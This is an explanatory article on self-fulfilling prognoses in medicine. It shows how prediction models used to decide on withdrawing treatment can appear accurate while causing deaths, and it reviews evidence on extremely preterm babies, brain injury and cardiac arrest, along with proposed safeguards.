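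In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive after six months, and the AUC is 0.60. If the patients with fast-growing tumors no longer get radiotherapy, only 20 of them survive that long, while nothing changes for the others. The AUC rises to 0.71, because the 20 additional deaths are all among patients whom the model had already ranked lower, so its ranking fits the outcomes better.

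Doctors sometimes use forecasts in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. They do not show that the score has harmed anyone. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. These results make the problem plausible but don't measure how often it occurs.

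A rising AUC can also be good news. If a hospital that had treated nobody began treating the patients with the best outlook, the AUC would rise because those patients were living longer. Interpreting the change requires knowing whom the hospital treated before.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, is more informative here. After the change in policy, the model still predicts a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on the old data will stay calibrated only if, for each kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference to the outcome. So if a hospital introduces a model to improve treatment decisions and the model stays perfectly calibrated, those decisions have not improved patients' outcomes.

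Retraining removes this warning sign. The new model will predict a 20% chance for patients with fast-growing tumors, which is correct for patients who no longer get radiotherapy. Similarly, the 0% model in the worked example remains perfectly calibrated as long as the hospital keeps its rule, while 14 of every 100 patients die when they could have lived.

The proofs cover a deliberately simple case. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, they either get the treatment or don't, and the mix of patients stays the same. Before the model is introduced, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. The worked example doesn't meet that last assumption, because doctors treated 20 patients out of 100, and most real hospitals wouldn't meet it either. This limits how far anyone can infer harm or benefit from a change in AUC. The radiotherapy case still shows that a good AUC does not make a model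 safe, because showing that takes only one counterexample.

### Predictions that prevent the outcome

Most medical predictions are supposed to help people avoid the predicted outcome. Mertens gives the example of a woman who learns that she carries a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, and has both breasts removed to prevent the cancer.

A model that works in this way can look inaccurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe one that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk, doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and only 20 develop low blood pressure. The model seems to overestimate the risk threefold, so the hospital may abandon it or retrain it to predict 20%. If doctors then stopped responding to the warnings, more patients would develop low blood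 pressure, and the hospital could see this in its records and correct the mistake, but it gets no such signal when it has stopped treating everyone with a certain brain injury.

Past treatment can also make patients look safer than they are. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. It rated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, and they would probably have done worse at home. The model made the same error as the 6% model, but in the opposite direction. Both models estimated risk under past care and could not predict what would happen if that care changed.

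### Remedies and what they require

The most direct remedy is prediction under intervention, a different kind of model that estimates a patient's outcome if doctors give or withhold a stated treatment. Suppose the hospital in the worked example had recorded how severe each injury was. Of the first 100 patients, 10 had milder injuries. Doctors treated all 10, and 5 survived. The other 90 had severe injuries. Doctors treated 10 of these, and 1 survived. Survival with treatment is therefore about 50% for milder injuries and 10% for severe ones. If doctors had treated all 100 patients, we would expect 5 survivors from the first group and 9 from the second, which gives the correct survival rate of 14%.

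This calculation depends on severely injured patients who got treatment, and very few did. If the one survivor among them had died, the estimate for all 100 patients would have been 5%, and if a second had lived, it would have been 23%. Once the 10% rule takes effect, there are no such patients, so the hospital would have to use older records or another hospital's.

It also needs a record of why doctors treated some patients and not others. If they chose those 10 severely injured patients because of small signs of recovery that nobody wrote down, the 10% figure is too high. Such gaps can be misleading. According to van Geloven and colleagues, a heart-risk model from New Zealand gives a certain woman an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease if she takes blood pressure medicine and 8% if she doesn't. The medicine is very unlikely to be the cause of the higher risk. Patients who take it have probably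 had high blood pressure in the past, which the model does not include.

Randomized trials avoid this problem because they assign the treatment at random, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. Without a trial, even checking the model depends on assumptions. The method in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) estimates how long treated patients would have lived without treatment, then compares the model's predictions with those estimates.

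A cluster-randomized trial tests the effect of using a model by randomly choosing which wards, hospitals or teams have access to it, then comparing patients' outcomes with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that it isolates the model's effect, but warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. In the worked example, a trial would find 6 survivors per 100 patients without the model and none with it, which is good reason to reject the model. But it would not reveal the other 8 avoidable deaths, because doctors in the comparison group would also be withdrawing treatment from patients who could have lived.

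Monitoring is cheaper. A hospital can track how many patients with each condition get treatment and how many survive, before and after it introduces a model. In the worked example, the number treated would drop from 20 in 100 to none, which staff should notice quickly. Proving that the model changed survival is harder, since staffing, drugs and the mix of patients may have changed too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring dealt mainly with predictive performance, which can look good even when using the model harms patients.

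Hospitals could also stop using such models to decide on treatment and keep them for planning care or supporting patients, an option van Geloven and colleagues raise. This would be hard to enforce in intensive care, where a doctor who has seen a 6% forecast is unlikely to forget it when talking to the family.

None of these measures can supply the missing observations unless doctors continue to treat some patients who are expected to die. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar approach for models that predict hospital readmission, in which some patients do not get the treatment the model recommends, so that researchers can collect data the model has not influenced. When a model predicts death, doctors would instead have to continue life support despite the prediction. Mertens, King and colleagues explain in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2021) why this is hard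 to justify for patients in a coma. If the prognosis is right, continued treatment may keep a patient alive in a condition that the patient and family wanted to avoid. Good care may therefore require doctors to act on the prognosis, even though they will then never learn whether it was correct.

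## What intensive care shows about withdrawal and prediction

Doctors who stop treatment because of a poor prognosis rarely find out whether the prognosis was right, but hospitals differ in when they stop. If one hospital stops treating a kind of patient and another continues, the second hospital's results suggest how the first hospital's patients might have fared with further treatment. Researchers have used such differences to study extreme prematurity and brain injury, the two conditions that Char and colleagues named in 2018.

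### Babies born at 22 and 23 weeks

A full pregnancy lasts about 40 weeks. When a baby is born at 22 or 23 weeks, doctors and parents choose between active treatment, such as a ventilator, and comfort care. Choosing comfort care means withholding treatment rather than withdrawing it, but both leave the same label in the records.

Rysavy, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Between-Hospital Variation in Treatment and Outcomes in Extremely Preterm Infants*, studied 4,987 babies born at 24 American hospitals from 2006 to 2011.

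| Weeks of pregnancy | Got active treatment | Survival, all babies | Survival, treated babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22.1% | 5.1% | 23.1% |
| 23 | 71.8% | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| 24 | 97.1% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| 26 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 81.6% |

Every untreated baby died within a day. Four of the hospitals treated no babies born at 22 weeks. A model trained only on their records would have predicted that every baby born that early would die, the error that Char and colleagues had warned about.

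The untreated babies would probably not have reached 23.1% survival with treatment. At 22 weeks, 28% of the treated babies had been exposed before birth to steroids, which help the lungs mature, compared with 5% of the untreated ones. Rysavy and colleagues therefore adjusted for steroids, birth weight and other characteristics. After adjustment, hospitals' rates of active treatment were associated with 78% of the remaining difference in survival between hospitals at 22 and 23 weeks, 22% at 24 weeks, and almost none at 25 and 26 weeks, when nearly every baby got treatment. We would expect this pattern if the treatment decision was driving the differences.

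The 78% is a share of the variation between hospitals, which was itself only about 13% of the variation in survival left after the adjustments. Even among hospitals that treated every baby born at 24 weeks, adjusted survival ranged from 42.4% to 69.9%. The study's data could not show whether hospitals differed because of their policies or because of what parents wanted.

The share of babies born at 22 weeks who got life support at American hospitals with advanced newborn units rose from 61.6% in 2020 to 73.7% in 2022, according to *Survival of Infants Born at 22 to 25 Weeks’ Gestation*. *National Survival Rates among 22-Week Live Births in the United States* (Jaber, Tran and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,994 births from 2019 to 2022. One-year survival was 34% with active treatment and 8.6% without it.

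This comparison probably overstates the benefit of treatment. Jaber and colleagues counted a baby as actively treated if it had more than one item from a list that includes admission to intensive care and more than six hours on a ventilator. A baby who dies in the first minutes can have neither. The 8.6% is also suspiciously high for babies without treatment. Some of them presumably had one item from the list, or were older than their records stated.

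Survival rates vary even more elsewhere. Hyland (2025), in *Outcomes of infants born at 21 weeks*, reports that 41 of 62 babies (66%) resuscitated at 22 weeks at the University of Iowa survived. *Determinants of survival in extremely preterm infants born at 22–23 weeks* gives the Japanese figure for 2018 to 2020 as 63%. But *Geographic Variation in Active Perinatal Management and Outcomes for Extremely Preterm Infants* found that no baby born at 22 weeks in New South Wales lived to one year, even with active management. At 23 weeks, 19.2% of all babies born alive there survived, as did 48.2% of those actively managed.

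Parents therefore need to know which babies a survival figure includes. In *When the Facts Aren't Really Facts*, Lantos (2026) criticizes a 2017 statement by American obstetricians for mixing treated and untreated babies when it put survival before 23 weeks at 5–6%. A calculator can avoid that mistake by including only treated babies, but it would still average over hospitals with very different results. *Neonatal Outcome and Treatment Perspectives of Preterm Infants* reports that the hospital of birth mattered as much as the length of the pregnancy in an updated American model for estimating survival.

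### Estimating what withdrawal hides after brain injury

Adults with brain injuries are harder to compare because their injuries vary more and doctors usually begin treatment before deciding whether to stop it. As many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, according to *Burying our mistakes*.

Sanders (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, applied propensity matching to data from TRACK-TBI, a study of traumatic brain injury at 18 American trauma centers. In this method, a statistical model uses facts such as age, social circumstances and the injury itself to estimate each patient's probability of having treatment withdrawn. Researchers then pair each patient who died after withdrawal with one who had a similar probability but stayed on treatment, and use the second patient's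 outcome to estimate how the first might have fared if treatment had continued.

The researchers matched 80 of the 90 patients who died after withdrawal with comparison patients. They could follow 56 of the comparison patients, and 31 of those had died by six months after injury. More than 30% of the 25 survivors, or roughly one in seven of the 56, had recovered at least partial independence. So most of the patients who died after withdrawal would probably have died or been severely disabled anyway, but a sizable minority might not have.

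The accuracy of that estimate depends on the matching, which can't account for signs of recovery missing from the data. The ten unmatched patients were among the oldest and most severely injured, and the results don't apply to them.

Recovery can also come later than most studies look for it. *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), from the University of Pittsburgh's hospital system (UPMC), reports that more than a third of its patients who were fully dependent three months after a severe head injury were at least partly independent by two years. A model trained on three-month labels would count all of those who recovered this way as bad outcomes. But these patients had survived for three months, so the figure can't be applied to everyone whose treatment doctors stop in the first week.

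As with premature babies, the hospital matters. In *Machine Learning Models to Predict Withdrawal of Life-sustaining Therapy*, Cobler-Lichter, Delamater and colleagues trained models on data from 155,639 American patients with head injuries to predict the decision to withdraw treatment. The three most important predictors were age, level of consciousness and the hospital's usual withdrawal rate. This may be because some hospitals receive patients whose injuries are worse in ways not recorded in the data. But John Kanter, a Pittsburgh neurosurgeon, told UPMC that "survival can depend on who is on call."

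### Asking experts about patients who died

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) used expert judgment instead of matching. When the heart stops, the brain goes without oxygen, and many resuscitated patients remain in a coma. The researchers studied 2,391 such patients from one center in Pittsburgh. Of these, 620 woke and left the hospital alive, 340 were brain dead or left unresponsive, and 1,431 died in circumstances that made it unclear whether they could have recovered. Three or four experts, from a pool of 38, reviewed each uncertain case with the original brain scans and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital if treatment had continued.

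In 63.8% of the cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. This headline figure is generous because it uses the most optimistic expert's estimate in each case and a very low threshold. All the experts put the chance at 1% or more in only 15.9% of cases, and at 10% or more in only 18 of the 1,431 cases. The median estimate was below 1%. Of these patients, 39% had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included them because doctors may have quietly held back some treatment, but many would surely have died regardless.

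It is hard to know how far to trust the experts. They did well on 30 disguised cases of patients who had recovered, never putting the chance of recovery at 25% or less. But their estimates for the patients who died can't be checked this way. The experts also knew how those patients had died, and had trained in hospitals where withdrawal is common, so their pessimism may be partly a product of the loop.

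Without the experts, the data show only that the recovery rate for the whole group was between 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have. This is the same problem as in the worked example, but in data from real patients.

### Patients who stayed on treatment

Some hospitals have kept treating patients with a poor prognosis, and their results are more discouraging. In *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues (2021) describe a Berlin hospital that usually observed comatose patients for at least seven days after cardiac arrest before withdrawing treatment. Some patients stayed on treatment despite poor test results, and long follow-up found no unexpected late recovery. The researchers took this as a sign that self-fulfilling prognoses were unlikely there.

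The same study shows the risk of relying on one test. Eighteen patients had almost no electrical activity in the brain five or more days after the arrest and had received no continuous sedation in the previous 24 hours. Seventeen did badly, but a 67-year-old woman had a favorable outcome. A hospital that withdrew treatment from everyone with that test result would never have learned that one of them could do well.

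Rohaut, Calligaris and colleagues (2024) followed patients in Paris whom a specialist team had assessed with up to a dozen kinds of evidence (*Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients*). None of those with a poor prognosis had a favorable outcome a year later, including the roughly two in five whose treatment was not withdrawn. This is good evidence that the team was usually right, but it can't rule out a small error rate. If 40 patients stay on treatment and none recovers, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 7%.

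These results conflict less with the American ones than they seem to, because the doctors made their predictions at different times. The Paris team assessed patients a median of 33 days after injury. In TRACK-TBI the median time to withdrawal was 5.4 days, and in the data that Cobler-Lichter and colleagues used it was under two days. The cause of injury matters too, since patients with head injuries did better in Paris than patients whose brains had lacked oxygen. A late prognosis based on several tests may be nearly certain even if an early one for the same patient was not.

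Even after cardiac arrest, where waiting seems to help less, deciding early to withdraw treatment carries some risk. In Pittsburgh, doctors who expected a poor neurological outcome withdrew treatment a median of 76 hours after the arrest. A quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

### Whether doctors act on predictions

Withdrawal of treatment is more common when doctors expect a poor outcome. In Paris, it followed 60.8% of poor prognoses, 15.5% of uncertain ones and 4.5% of good ones. But the injury that leads to a poor prognosis is also a reason to stop treatment, so these figures don't show how much the forecast itself affects the decision. Testing that requires giving doctors a prediction they would not otherwise have had.

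Murray, Teasdale and colleagues tested computer predictions in British neurosurgical units in *Does Prediction of Outcome Alter Patient Management?* (1993). When doctors had the predictions, they used less intensive care for the head-injury patients with the worst forecasts. Char's argument requires that predictions change care in this way, and the study found this effect with conventional statistics 25 years before the 2018 article.

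The SUPPORT trial, published as *A Controlled Trial to Improve Care for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients* two years after Murray's study, had a contrary result. Doctors received survival estimates for their patients, and a nurse helped to pass on the patients' wishes. The trial found no change in the timing of orders not to resuscitate or in the days that dying patients spent in intensive care. Doctors can evidently ignore a forecast, at least when their routine doesn't require them to respond to it.

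More recent systems also prompt clinicians to act on the prediction. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested machine-learning forecasts of death among cancer patients, combined with messages prompting clinicians to discuss the patient's goals. These conversations became several times as common among high-risk patients. In a follow-up published in 2023, they found that fewer of the patients who died had received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks. Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz (2026), in *The PALLI-AI Framework*, cite another trial, in which an AI tool raised the rate of palliative care consultations by 44%.

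Both results may well be good for patients, because chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life seldom helps and palliative care can accompany treatment meant to prolong life. The results also show that machine-learning forecasts can change care near the end of life, which Char and colleagues had assumed without testing. But neither trial addressed whether a forecast would lead doctors to turn off a ventilator.

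Nobody appears to have documented the whole loop in a deployed machine-learning system. Hospitals could record a model's scores, the doctors' decisions and any retraining, but researchers would also have to show that patients who died after withdrawal could have lived. Mora-Delgado and colleagues applied their checklist to four published studies of AI tools for palliative care, and none of the studies reported a safeguard against self-fulfilling prognoses.

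### Race and withdrawal

Most of the evidence suggests that doctors withdraw treatment less often from Black patients than from white patients. If they withdrew it more often, Char's two problems, biased data and self-fulfilling prognoses, would plainly reinforce each other. In *Withdrawal of Life-supporting Treatment in Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2020), Williamson and colleagues found that Black patients in American trauma centers were less likely than white patients to have treatment withdrawn. Among the babies born at 22 weeks whom Rysavy and colleagues studied, about 32% of Black babies got active treatment, compared with 15% of white babies and 10% of white Hispanic babies. Those percentages are unadjusted and rest on only 79 treated babies. Treatment also depended heavily on the hospital, so the differences may mostly reflect where the families lived.

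Less withdrawal could reflect families' values, distrust of doctors, or doctors talking less openly with Black families about the prognosis, so it does not necessarily mean better care. Biased data and self-fulfilling prognoses can still make each other worse even when withdrawal is less common.

Suppose a hospital has 100 Black and 100 white patients who are equally ill, and 50 in each group would survive with treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from 20 of the Black patients and 40 of the white patients, chosen without regard to their prospects. Then 40 Black and 30 white patients survive. A model that ignores race will give everyone a 35% chance, which is too low for both groups. For Black patients it is even lower than the survival rate in the hospital's own records, because the more frequent withdrawals from white patients lower everyone's score. If the hospital then rationed beds by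 the score, Black patients would lose priority because of decisions made mostly about white patients.

A model that included race would predict 40% and 30%, putting white patients at a disadvantage unrelated to their illness. Engineers determine which error occurs by how they build the model.

### Safeguards at the bedside

The simplest safeguard is to wait. Guidelines for cardiac arrest generally advise doctors to delay the prognosis for at least 72 hours, and the Berlin hospital usually waited a week. Combining tests also helps. In Paris, the share of uncertain prognoses fell from 57.5% to 32.1% when the team used six or more kinds of evidence, and accuracy rose. But few hospitals have the equipment or specialists for this, and doctors do not always wait. In a German group of cardiac arrest patients, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of those whose prognosis was still indeterminate,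 according to *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*.

Researchers can also keep the results of a new test from the doctors who decide on treatment, so that the results can't influence the outcomes they predict. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported taking this precaution. But withholding a recording of brain activity that might predict a poor outcome can also keep doctors from seeing seizures that need treatment. Nor does the precaution fully prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If doctors withdraw treatment because an older test wrongly predicts a poor outcome, and the new test makes the same error, the new test will look correct.

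*Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (Holgersson, Niemelä and colleagues, 2025) describes a related precaution in a trial of fever control after cardiac arrest, which plans to enroll 3,500 patients. A physician who doesn't know which treatment a patient received will assess the prognosis at 72 hours. This should stop doctors' hopes for one treatment from influencing who stays on life support. It won't prevent mistaken prognoses, but those would affect both groups alike.

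Lantos suggests a time-limited trial of treatment for premature babies, in which doctors begin intensive care, agree with the parents on what they hope to see, and reassess after days or weeks. This gives the baby a chance without committing anyone to continue indefinitely. But about three-quarters of the treated babies born at 22 weeks in Rysavy's study died, some presumably after painful procedures, and a third of the survivors had severe impairments.

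Doctors also see the harms of waiting more readily than its benefits. Mertens and colleagues point out that doctors see patients survive in a condition their families consider unacceptable, but never see the recoveries that would have happened if treatment had continued. Experience can therefore push even careful doctors toward earlier withdrawal. They do have reason to worry about bad survival. Among the Paris patients with a good prognosis, 36.4% were severely disabled and dependent on others a year later. Some of the Berlin patients who stayed on treatment despite poor test results left the hospital still unconscious. A patient who starts to breathe unaided during the wait may live unconscious for years, and the family can no longer ask doctors to turn off a ventilator.
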